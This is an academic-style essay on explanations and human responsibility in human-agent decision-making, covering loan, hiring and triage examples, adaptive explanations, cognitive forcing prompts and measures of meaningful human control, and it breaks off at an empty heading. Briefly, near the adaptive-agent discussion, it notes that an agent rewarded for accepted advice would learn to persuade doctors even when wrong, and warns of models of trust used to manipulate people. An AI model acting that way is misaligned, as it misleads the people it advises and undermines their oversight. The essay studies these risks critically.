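They start from the premise that a person is directly morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters morally. In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, follows a hiring system's recommendation to reject April, a Black woman. The system is biased, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it because it is accredited. He knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination.

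In the next case, Herbert has placed April among the top three applicants and the system has not. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and without an explanation he cannot tell whether he or the system is right, so either choice would be arbitrary. The system's advice could improve his decision most when it differs from his own judgement, but that is also when he most needs to compare the reasons behind it with his own.

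The comparison should show the loan officer where he and the agent disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as the applicant's income, or about how a fact should count. For example, the agent subtracts points for a short time in a job, but the loan officer may give this no weight because the applicant is a newly qualified nurse. On Baum, Mantel and colleagues' account, an explanation should therefore identify the facts that counted for and against the recommendation, how strongly each counted, and any fact that cancelled or weakened another.

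They think knowing what would have changed the outcome is often not enough. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He still can't tell whether the system treated the bribe as evidence against April's integrity or only as a reason to ignore her degree, and he might agree with only one of these.

But it is debatable whether an AI system has reasons at all. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that current methods cannot provide reasons for the output of black-box models. If a colleague recommended refusal because the applicant was new in his job, the officer could ask why that mattered, and the colleague could answer from his own beliefs and concerns. An attribution gives her only the −4. Graff warns that treating such output as reasons may create false expectations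 and lead people to rely on the system too much. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque, which would answer the objection that people also simplify when they explain their decisions.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues use "reason" in a weaker sense than Graff does, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. They accept that explanations of complex models will be approximate. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue against four objections to explaining AI outputs by the systems' reasons, and *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a first step towards a technical method.

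Designers can settle much of this dispute through careful wording. The officer needs to know which facts moved the score and by how much, and a causal explanation can tell her that. Graff's warning about over-reliance still matters, so it would be better to write "these facts lowered the score" than "the agent's reasons for refusal", and to let the officer judge whether they are good reasons.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it, in reply to philosophers who deny that accurate systems need to be explainable. It cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system,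 they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The experiment undermines the claim that a system's accuracy is enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped.

Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the system. A bank officer assisted by an opaque agent could meet this requirement by using the applicant's documents to justify a refusal. Buijsman would object if the bank reduced her job to checking the agent's output.

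Baum, Mantel and colleagues also concede that Herbert could sometimes settle a disagreement by following whichever party has the better record, though they note that such records are hard to establish in hiring. Their argument is about when it is fair to blame someone. Their proposal gives the officer what she needs to answer for a decision, but they did not run experiments to test whether she would then *feel* responsible for it.

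### Explaining so that teammates can coordinate

Sometimes a person needs to know what the agent will do next so that she can plan around it, but doesn't need to judge its decision. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, expected explanations to help people adapt to the agent's plans and trust its messages enough to act on them.

In one experiment, 16 people played a game called BlocksWorld for Teams. A person and an agent searched rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order, but could not see each other. Everyone played once with an agent that reported only what it saw and did, such as going to a certain room, and also played with an agent that added its goal, such as going there to look for an orange block.

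| Measure | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| People who thought the agent gave just enough information | 15 | 6 |

Knowing the agent's goals gave people a significantly better idea of what it was doing, but the teams were no faster. Harbers and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people could usually guess the agent's goal from its actions or that they lost time reading. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) later also found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. Designers should therefore measure coordination directly rather than infer it from whether people like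 the explanations.

Harbers and colleagues argue that explanations should also suit the agent's role. An agent that advises one person can explain which rules it applied and what justifies them, as older expert systems did. They think a more equal teammate should explain its goals and intentions, because people understand each other's behaviour in those terms. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes teams in which people oversee an agent, receive its support, or work alongside it. In simulation studies, Verhagen found that the effects of explanations depend on how much the teammates rely on each other, so a result from one kind of team may not hold in another.

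People also want an agent to respond to what they are doing. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an agent announced each subtask as it chose it. One participant wanted it to notice a human mistake and then wait or suggest a correction. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) similarly found that most explanation-related messages between people in a simulated emergency asked for clarification of a decision or action. At the bank, the officer should be able to tell the agent that the photograph is a second payslip, and the agent should then recalculate the score.

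Someone who may have to take over from an agent needs to know beforehand where it is likely to fail. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes showing them a few selected examples of the agent's behaviour in different situations. The bank's manager could see such examples before deciding which kinds of application to leave to the agent.

### One refusal, three explanations

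The officer has to decide whether to refuse the loan, so she needs the facts behind the recommendation in a form she can check:

> The agent recommends refusal. The score is 49, below the cut-off of 55 set by the head of credit. The applicant's income is €2,400 a month, according to one payslip, and repayments would take 37.5% of it (−15). He has been in his job for eight months (−4) and has missed no payments (+6). The agent would have recommended approval if his income were about €2,610 a month. It did not use one page of the file, which it could not read.

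This explanation combines an attribution with a contrast, and its last sentence helps the officer find the mistake. She reads the photograph, adds the €600 and approves the loan. If anyone asks why she overruled the agent, she can point to the missing income. The explanation leaves out a confidence figure because the bank has no good record of whether its past refusals were right.

The manager doesn't need to assess the applicant's finances. He has to decide who should take the case:

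> The agent has passed this application to an officer because it could not read one page of the file. If you return the application, the agent will refuse the loan without using that page. An officer needs about 12 minutes.

The first sentence is contrastive because the agent's only alternative was to keep the case. The second gives a consequence. Without it, he could send the case back to save 12 minutes and not realise that he had in effect refused the loan.

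The head of credit has to decide whether this is one unlucky applicant or a fault in the rules. She is considering a rule that the agent must not recommend anything until an officer has entered the contents of every unreadable page. The agent tests the rule on last month's applications:

> The rule would have affected 40 of 500 applications. The agent had recommended refusing 25 of these and approving 15. With the missing pages included, 10 of the refusals become approvals and 2 of the approvals become refusals. At six minutes per application, officers would have spent four hours entering the pages.

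She can see that the rule would help some applicants and count against others, who may have sent debt details that the agent could not read. She still doesn't know whether the ten extra borrowers would have repaid their loans. If she adopts the rule, she should check their repayments later.

The bank should also be careful about what it tells the applicant. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* warns that explanations produced after a decision can make the algorithm seem to blame and obscure its developers' responsibility. They can also give the people affected a false sense of control. Suppose the officer had followed the agent and the bank had told the applicant that €2,610 a month would have been enough. The applicant might have blamed his wages, even though he had already sent proof that he earned more.

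## Matching explanations to workload, time pressure and trust

An explanation that suits the loan officer's role still has no effect if she doesn't read it. She may have too many applications waiting, or she may trust the agent so much that checking seems pointless. Either way, she misses the line about the unreadable page and refuses the loan. The health professionals in the triage simulation also left most explanations unread.

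People who trust an agent too much have little reason to read the explanations that designers often hope will correct that trust. Some researchers have therefore built agents that estimate a person's cognitive state, meaning her current workload, time pressure, attention and trust in the agent, and adapt their explanations to it. The results so far are mixed, and people who worked with one of these agents scored lower than those whose agent varied its explanations at random.

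### Too little time or too much trust?

A doctor who accepts a recommendation within two seconds may be in a hurry, or she may trust the agent too much. If she is in a hurry, the agent should give her less to read. If she trusts it too much, a shorter explanation could make things worse, because she needs a reason to look more closely, such as a symptom that doesn't fit the recommendation.

| | Her trust is about right | She trusts the agent too much |
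|---|---|---|
| She has time | The usual explanation | A specific reason why the advice could be wrong |
| She is short of time | One or two key facts | A specific reason, and less other work |

A doctor who is both hurried and too trusting is the hardest to help, since even a one-sentence explanation takes time she doesn't have. Instead of explaining, the agent could take over some of her routine work. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that people felt the least workload with an agent that took their workload into account when it automated tasks, but the reduction was clearest when they were under little stress.

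A hospital could find out which problem a doctor has by comparing how she works on busy and quiet days. If she reads the explanations only on quiet days, she probably lacks time on the busy ones. If she never reads them, she more likely trusts the agent too much, but she may also have got used to hurrying. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 159 people solve puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. Those who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after the timers disappeared, though practice may explain part of this.

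A doctor may be right to accept most of an agent's advice if the agent is far more accurate than she is. But her trust is excessive if she also accepts advice she could have recognised as wrong.

### How an agent adapts, and where it goes wrong

An adaptive agent repeatedly estimates the person's state, chooses when, how much and in what form to explain, and then checks whether the explanation helped.

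Each signal that the agent could use for its estimate has more than one possible cause.

| Signal | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She answers quickly | Time pressure or too much trust | The case is easy, or she is experienced |
| She follows nearly all the advice | Too much trust | The advice is nearly always right |
| She rates her own trust or workload | The state she describes | She answers carelessly, or worries about who will see the rating |
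| Her heart rate rises | Stress or a high workload | She has just run down a corridor |

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested five methods an agent could use to infer people's trust from behaviour, based on facts such as how often the AI had recently been right. They compared the estimates with people's own ratings. None of the methods scored above 0.5 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

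An F1 of 0.5 could mean that a doctor trusts the agent too much in 20 of 100 decisions, and the agent gives 20 warnings, of which only ten are correct. It misses half of the decisions in which she needs a warning and interrupts her ten times for no reason. Time pressure is easier to estimate, because the agent can count the waiting patients without guessing what the doctor is thinking.

The agent can also estimate a person's workload or trust correctly and still choose the wrong explanation. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes short summaries for people with a high workload, which seems sensible for routine cases. But the workload may be high because the case is difficult, so the agent may withhold detail when the doctor needs it. The paper also suggests "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations" when an AI's poor performance has reduced trust. Correcting the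 mistake is useful, but reassurance would be harmful if the doctor has good reason to trust the AI less.

People may like an explanation that doesn't help them, so their preferences are an uncertain guide to the best form of explanation. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) therefore describes an agent that balances what a person prefers against what helps them avoid mistakes. In its studies, people most preferred explanations in words and made the fewest mistakes with them.

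The last step fails if the agent counts every accepted recommendation as a success, because it would then learn to persuade the doctor even when it is wrong. The agent should instead check whether she accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, but a hospital may not know which advice was good until days later. Constant adjustment may also increase workload. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, people reported the highest workload with the version of the agent that kept learning during the task, perhaps because they found it unpredictable.

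### What happened when agents adapted their explanations

There is little direct evidence about adaptation over time. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and concluded that researchers often neglect adaptability. Most of the studies examined how teams divide roles and coordinate, and few examined how teams improve in the long term.

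#### Adapting to the clock

In an experiment first published in 2022 and included in his 2026 dissertation, Verhagen had 72 people search for victims with a simulated robot, assigning 18 to each of four versions of the robot. One version sent only requests for help. Another reported what it saw and did, and a third also gave its reasons every time. The fourth, adaptive version usually gave each kind of reason only once, and when less than five minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages.

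Every participant did one task in which they could work almost independently of the robot and another in which they depended on it heavily. Verhagen paused each task twice to test whether participants knew what the robot was doing. The table gives the averages for the task in which they depended heavily on the robot.

| Robot's messages | Workload (0 to 100) | Correct answers about the robot |
|---|---|---|
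| Requests for help only | 44.6 | 56.3% |
| Facts | 39.2 | 59.1% |
| Facts and reasons | 37.2 | 70.9% |
| Adaptive | 36.7 | 68.9% |

The kind of message had no significant effect on workload or team performance. Only the people who always received reasons knew significantly more about the robot than those who received just requests for help. The adaptive version came close, but there is no evidence that it was better than always giving reasons.

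The constant explanations didn't appear to overload anyone, so the adaptive version had little to improve. It might be more useful to someone busier, such as a doctor with ten patients waiting. It adapted only to time pressure and to what it had already explained, not to the individual. Verhagen suggested adapting to a model of the person's workload, trust or understanding instead.

#### Adapting to the person

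*Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) later tested this with 60 people. They had eight minutes to rescue victims with an agent that gave advice about obstacles and injuries, and they earned more points for victims with critical injuries. For a quarter of them, the agent varied the amount of explanation at random. For the others, it matched its explanations to an estimate of their trust, based on how often they followed its suggestions, their performance, based on their score, or their workload, based on the task's mental and emotional demands.

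| The agent adapted to | It explained more when | Significant differences from random explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust seemed to fall | Higher trust |
| Performance | Performance seemed to fall | Lower score (19.2 against 25.0), higher satisfaction (4.23 against 3.74) |
| Workload | Workload seemed to fall | Higher trust (3.77 against 3.43) |

Participants who were doing badly received the most to read, and Verhagen and colleagues think these participants probably lost time and points by reading it. They were still more satisfied with their explanations, so a designer who asked only whether people liked the explanations would have chosen the agent with the lowest scores. Adapting the explanations to workload did not significantly reduce the workload people reported.

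The agent that adapted to trust also had a questionable goal. It explained less to people who followed its suggestions, so someone who accepted everything got the least help in spotting mistakes. Higher trust is an improvement only if the advice is trustworthy, and the experiment didn't test whether it was. With 15 people per group and several outcomes compared, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

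#### Explaining why the advice may be wrong

Srinivasan and Thomason's agents gave people who trusted the AI a reason to doubt it. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and other participants answered school science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

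Given unadapted advice, doctors switched from their own answer to a wrong diagnosis in 26% of cases when they trusted the AI highly, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive version gave reasons for its advice when trust was below 5, and reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both kinds of reason improved decisions by doctors and lay participants. Another experiment used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and compared 30 people who received adapted explanations with 30 who did not. The results below cover science questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

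| Measure | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People generally benefited less when the AI gave the same kind of reason every time. In one version of the science task, where the AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting people did worse with constant warnings than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop examining warnings they always see.

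This is the best evidence for adapting to trust, but the conditions were favourable. People reported their trust after every problem, so the agent did not have to guess it. They also learned the correct answer each time, so they could adjust their trust. A doctor in a crowded emergency unit can't stop to report trust after each decision, or adjust it by checking the correct answer. The explanations may also have changed who reported high or low trust, so the groups in the table may have differed in other ways. In the main experiments, people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and the wait itself may have helped.

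#### Letting people ask

The agent could avoid guessing by letting people request an explanation. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* compared three groups, with 279 people in total. One group could always see an agent's beliefs about their goal, one could see them only by pressing a button, and one could never see them. The groups did not differ significantly in speed, number of steps or mental workload, and people who pressed the button more often did no better.

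A button suits a doctor who knows she needs an explanation but wants to choose when to see it. It does little for a doctor who trusts the agent too much, because she won't think to press it.

### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a person before she can accept advice automatically, for example by making her wait or asking for her own answer first. The idea comes from safety practices such as checklists in aviation and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that these interruptions made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. But people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

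Swaroop and colleagues measured the drawbacks of one such prompt under time pressure. In their second experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. Some saw the AI's advice at once, while others had to answer first and could then revise. Half of the participants worked with timers on the screen. In the table, bad advice means that the AI recommended a medicine that was wrong or not the best one.

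| | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed bad advice, no timers | 41% | 36% |
| Followed bad advice, timers | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no timers | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timers | 41 | 55 |
| Accuracy score, timers (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice made people less likely to follow bad advice, but each puzzle took 14 seconds longer and their accuracy was not significantly higher. In 20 minutes, a person would finish about 29 puzzles if the advice came first, but only about 22 if they answered first. Asking people to answer first may be worth the time when a mistake could kill a patient, but requiring it for every routine decision would waste time.

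It may be better to prompt only some people to answer before seeing the advice, and only on difficult cases. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad advice. In the group that followed it more often, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure. The other group was about as accurate either way, and usually faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, but people's behaviour in the first half of the experiment predicted their behaviour in the second. A hospital could look for the tendency to follow bad advice by using practice cases that contain known errors.

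Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't stop everyone from accepting wrong advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors always gave their own diagnosis first, yet those who trusted the AI highly still switched to a wrong one in about a quarter of cases. In the science task, a ten-second pause after the advice improved the decisions of people with high trust, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

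*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three prompts failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A prompt should therefore direct the doctor to something she can check quickly. A doctor who is only told to think carefully may wait a moment and accept the advice anyway.

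These experiments measured decisions, time and reliance, so they don't show whether people feel more responsible after a prompt. A doctor who has written down her own answer might find it harder to see the final decision as the agent's, but she might also blame the agent for changing her mind.

### A rule for triage

A hospital that uses decision support could combine these findings by showing the doctor a visual cue by default, a short explanation of why the agent's recommendation differs from hers when they disagree, and the full detail when time pressure eases.

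The doctor first taps home, ward or intensive care so that the agent can compare her choice with its own. If they match, the agent shows a small grey mark. It doesn't use a green tick because that would suggest the choice is correct, and both of them may have relied on the same faulty reading. A separate symbol warns her if an important fact is missing, whether or not they agree.

Suppose she chooses the ward and the agent recommends intensive care. It shows her one sentence:

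> You chose the ward. The agent recommends intensive care because the patient's oxygen level fell from 94% to 88% in the past hour.

She looks at the patient and sees that the sensor has slipped off his finger. After she refits it, the reading returns to 94%, so she keeps her choice and marks the earlier reading as wrong. If the agent had shown a long list of weighted facts instead, she might have missed that reading.

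The extra time is small. If she sees ten patients an hour, needs five seconds to enter each choice and spends 15 seconds on each of two disagreements, the rule takes 80 seconds. Reading a full explanation for 40 seconds per patient would take nearly seven minutes. (These times are invented, and the hospital would have to measure its own.)

If practice cases show that a doctor often gives up a correct answer for the agent's wrong one, the agent can add a reason against its own recommendation, such as "a loose sensor could cause this reading". It should do this only when it and the doctor disagree, so that she doesn't get used to ignoring these reasons.

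After the rush, the agent lists the patients for whom the doctor changed her mind, with the full explanations. The hospital should set aside time for her to review them, because people who have been hurrying may continue to hurry. A review can still help a patient who is waiting on a ward, but it comes too late for someone who needed the last intensive care bed. When two patients need that bed, the agent should immediately show the doctor the important facts about both, however busy she is.

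### Privacy, and control over what the person sees

An agent that adapts to a doctor's trust or stress has to collect information about her. Her manager might want to use the same records to judge her work. If she suspects this, she may wait a few seconds before accepting each recommendation to look careful, which would make her response times useless for measuring her trust or stress.

The records could also make her a moral crumple zone. After a death, an investigator might see that she accepted the agent's advice in two seconds, but not that 12 patients were waiting. The hospital should record the queue too, and keep individual estimates of trust or stress out of performance reviews. It can avoid much of the problem by adapting explanations to the queue and to disagreements, without heart-rate monitors or a permanent trust score. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that an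 AI is modelling their trust.

A more basic worry is that the agent influences which of its own recommendations the doctor questions. If it wrongly estimates that she is overloaded and hides the details of a bad recommendation, she still has the authority to overrule it but lacks the information that would give her a reason to.

Srinivasan and Thomason also warn against using models of people's trust to manipulate them. One of their own experiments came close to this, because the screen said the AI was "thinking" while it did no extra reasoning. They note that a company may worry more about doctors relying on its AI too much than too little, because over-reliance could make the company liable. A company that charged for each accepted recommendation might have the opposite preference. In either case, the doctor could be held responsible for decisions that the company had steered for its own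 reasons.

But a screen that never adapts also directs attention, since some information has to come first and nobody can read everything. An adaptive agent can support the doctor's control if she knows the rule it follows and can change that rule. She might set the agent before the shift to interrupt her only about disagreements and missing facts. She should also be able to open the full explanation at any time, and the agent should never remove a warning because it estimates that she is too busy or already trusts it enough.

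## Measuring responsibility and control in a team

A hospital that lets the doctor decide when the agent may interrupt her still has to find out whether the design works. It should measure four things separately rather than rely on a single overall score, because the doctor might feel responsible for decisions she cannot change, or have full authority over decisions that she regards as the agent's.

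| What to measure | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | Does she think the decision is hers to answer for and put right? | Her answers about particular decisions |
| Felt control | Does she believe she could have changed it? | Her answers about the same decisions |
| Actual influence | How far did the outcome depend on her? | Records, and reruns of the agent without her |
| Conduct | Does she check the agent and correct its mistakes? | What she does when the agent is wrong |

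Researchers have developed methods that cover parts of this list, but several of them mix these things together.

### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is how much control a person feels they have. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority, such as triage guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values, which matters most when the rules give no clear answer. For example, guidelines that favour both younger and fitter patients don't settle whether a fit old man or an unfit young man should get the bed.

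In their triage experiment, they measured subjective control with a questionnaire and by showing participants four randomly chosen patients again and asking how content they were with each decision. They measured normative control by compliance with the guidelines, and moral control by agreement with the participant's stated priorities.

The measures of subjective control do not distinguish control from satisfaction. A doctor can be content with where the agent sent a patient even if she had no say in it. The questionnaire's statement about a good distribution of care has the same flaw. Van den Bosch and colleagues also note that participants may have thought only of their own decisions when they rated it, but they had none to rate when the agent decided everything.

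It would be clearer to show the doctor one decision and ask, "Could you have changed this before it took effect?" Van den Bosch and colleagues also came to doubt rating scales, because people have to remember how a decision felt. They suggest reconstructing the situation, having the person make the decision again, and interviewing them about it.

Compliance with guidelines is only indirect evidence of control. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that a team may comply by coincidence or because somebody programmed the agent well. A hospital could check this by running the agent alone on the same patients. If it complies just as often without the doctor, the team's compliance is no evidence that she controls the agent. The people who judge compliance should also know how many beds were free at the time, which the nurse who judged it in the triage experiment did not know.

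The measure of moral control didn't work, since participants' stated priorities did not predict the team's decisions. The simple questions and the way of counting decisions may have contributed. Another possible reason is that the score covered all 16 decisions, although participants were supposed to use their own values only where the guidelines gave no clear answer. A better test would use pairs of patients whom the guidelines treat alike but who differ in one characteristic, such as whether they have children. The researchers could then count how often the team chose the patient whom the doctor's values favoured.

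None of the three measures covers whether people feel responsible for what the agent does, so a hospital that used only these would have to add a question about that.

### A score that equals its weakest part

For their firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues converted five measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the overall score for meaningful human control. The last column gives an invented example.

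| Part | How they measured it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | Agreement with seven statements, for instance about time pressure | 0.60 |
| Involvement | Questions about the situation, such as how many victims the team had rescued | 0.75 |
| Understanding of the agent | Questions about the agent, such as what it would do next | 0.50 |
| Interaction with the agent | How often the person was right to take over a decision, give it away or leave it alone | 0.90 |
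| Understanding of moral responsibility | Ratings of the person's own responsibility and the agent's, averaged | 0.70 |

The overall score is 0.50. If training raises the person's understanding of the agent to 0.80, the score rises only to 0.60, because experienced control is then the lowest part. The average of the five parts rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

The method takes the lowest part rather than the average because a strength in one area may not make up for a weakness in another. A supervisor who understands a robot perfectly but has no time to intervene isn't in control of it, although her average might be respectable. The method comes from research on automated driving, where it is called the cascade approach.

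*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports that five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science discussed the cascade approach in an online focus group before the experiment. Most found the approach valuable, and none knew a better way to quantify the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. But the experts wanted to keep the score for each part, because combining the scores discards information.

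The paper illustrates this with two supervisors, each scored in four steps. No score can be higher than the one before it. An overloaded supervisor gets 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one gets 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded supervisor has the lower final score, but her only weakness may be that she cannot interact with the robot properly, perhaps because it sends too many messages. The inexperienced supervisor may also have a poor understanding of the robot and of her own responsibility, which would take longer to fix.

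The experts also opposed setting a pass mark. They saw meaningful control as a matter of degree, and one objected that a threshold would automate a judgement that the scores should only inform. They did not think a single outcome could settle whether someone was in control, since a person in control can still make a mistake. All five considered it very important to find out why a supervisor had failed to notice a morally sensitive decision. If she had no means of noticing it, the designer may be responsible instead. This advice seems sound, but it came from one 90-minute discussion of statements written by the researchers, and nobody has shown that a higher score predicts better supervision.

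In the firefighting experiment, understanding of the agent was the lowest-scoring part in 39.46% of cases, followed by involvement and experienced control (19.05% each), understanding of moral responsibility (12.24%), and interaction with the agent (10.20%). This ranking is a weak reason to prioritise explaining the agent better, because a percentage of correct answers is not comparable with a rating of one's own control. Harder questions would have made understanding the lowest part more often. About half of the questions about the agent were about which victim it had found in which office, and a supervisor could forget that but still know exactly when the agent would hand her a decision.

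Using the lowest part as the overall score also exaggerates the effect of bad luck. In each task, participants answered eight questions about the situation and eight about the agent. Someone who gets 75% of both kinds right on average will usually do a little worse on one set than the other, and the lower result will average about 67%. The other three parts can only lower the score further. Hospitals should therefore use the score to find possible weaknesses rather than to rank staff.

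### How much of the decision was the person's?

Actual influence can be calculated from records. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of causal responsibility as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | everything the machine contributed) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the team carries out, and H is again entropy. The machine's contribution consists of the information it gathers, its analysis and the action it selects. The model attributes any uncertainty about Z that remains once these are known to the person. If the machine gives yes-or-no advice (Y) and the person's choice (X) is final, this reduces to the simpler ratio for yes-or-no decisions:

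Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the advice and the choice together. Douer and Meyer (2019) misprint the last numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). The error makes no difference if the machine advises yes as often as the person chooses yes, but otherwise it can give the wrong share.

Suppose an agent recommends approving half of all loan applications, and a loan officer departs from its advice at random in 10% of cases. H(X) is then 1 bit, so her share equals H(X|Y), as it did for the doctor who departed from one recommendation in ten:

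H(X|Y) = −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

Even rare departures from the agent's advice raise an officer's share considerably. If she departs from it in 5% of cases, her share is 0.29. But if she always did the opposite, her share would be 0, because the advice would completely determine her choice.

Random departures from the agent's advice probably should not count as responsibility. Suppose the agent gives wrong advice on ten of 100 applications, recommending approval for five and refusal for five. A careful officer corrects those ten and follows the rest of the advice. A careless officer also overrules five approvals and five refusals, but picks them at random.

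| | Share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | – | 90 |
| Agent with careful officer | 0.469 | 100 |
| Agent with careless officer | 0.469 | 82 on average |

The careless officer corrects one mistake on average and spoils nine good decisions. Her departures should count in a causal sense, because some applicants lost their loans through her actions and she ought to answer for that. But they are not evidence that she exercised judgement. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem when they apply the model to yes-or-no advice by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of all the available information. Real officers get tired and click the wrong button, so a bank also has to check whether their departures were justified.

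Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a way to judge a single past action. One of their examples is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned. Ignoring a warning may be reasonable if most warnings are false, so they compare the expected value (U) of what the person did with that of the best action, given what the person knew at the time:

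Reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

The best action scores 1, and an action worth two units less scores 0.14. But if an investigator doubled all the values, the second action would score 0.02, so the investigator has to justify the scale.

The 2018 measure also doesn't distinguish a doctor who examines every patient and always reaches the same conclusion as the agent from one who never looks, because both get a share of 0. For single events, Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper adds a measure of how much a person's own information contributed to their beliefs about the situation. It equals 0.5 if the person's information and the machine's would each have led to the same beliefs.

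The formula also leaves out influence that comes before the agent's output. Under supervised autonomy, the doctor's share is 0 because the agent makes every decision, even if her stated priorities changed many of them. The hospital could measure this influence by rerunning the agent on the same patients without her priorities and counting how many decisions change.

### Calculated and felt responsibility

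The formula can also predict a person's share before anyone builds the system. Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper does this for a weapon that identifies targets but lets a human decide whether to attack. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and both weigh mistakes in the same way, the human's share drops below 20%.

To test such predictions, Douer and Meyer had 60 students judge from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green signal showed what an automated system had concluded. Some students had an easier version of the task, which made them more accurate. Every student worked with two systems, one more accurate than the other.

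| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when less accurate students had the more accurate system. These students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the signal. A larger human share can therefore mean worse decisions, and a designer shouldn't try to maximise it.

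After working with each system, students rated how much they had used its signals, whether they had relied on them more than on their own judgement, and whether they could have done as well without it. In this experiment and a second one, the calculated shares correlated strongly with both these ratings and the measured shares. People can evidently judge roughly how much they contribute to a simple task when they learn after every choice whether it was correct, which loan officers rarely do.

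Douer and Meyer call these ratings subjective responsibility, but the questions are about contribution. A student might say she mostly followed the signal and still feel responsible for every defective item she let through. Another question was whether a human who uses the system remains responsible for the classification, but it was about people in general. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people with more influence feel more answerable for the result.

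### A test protocol

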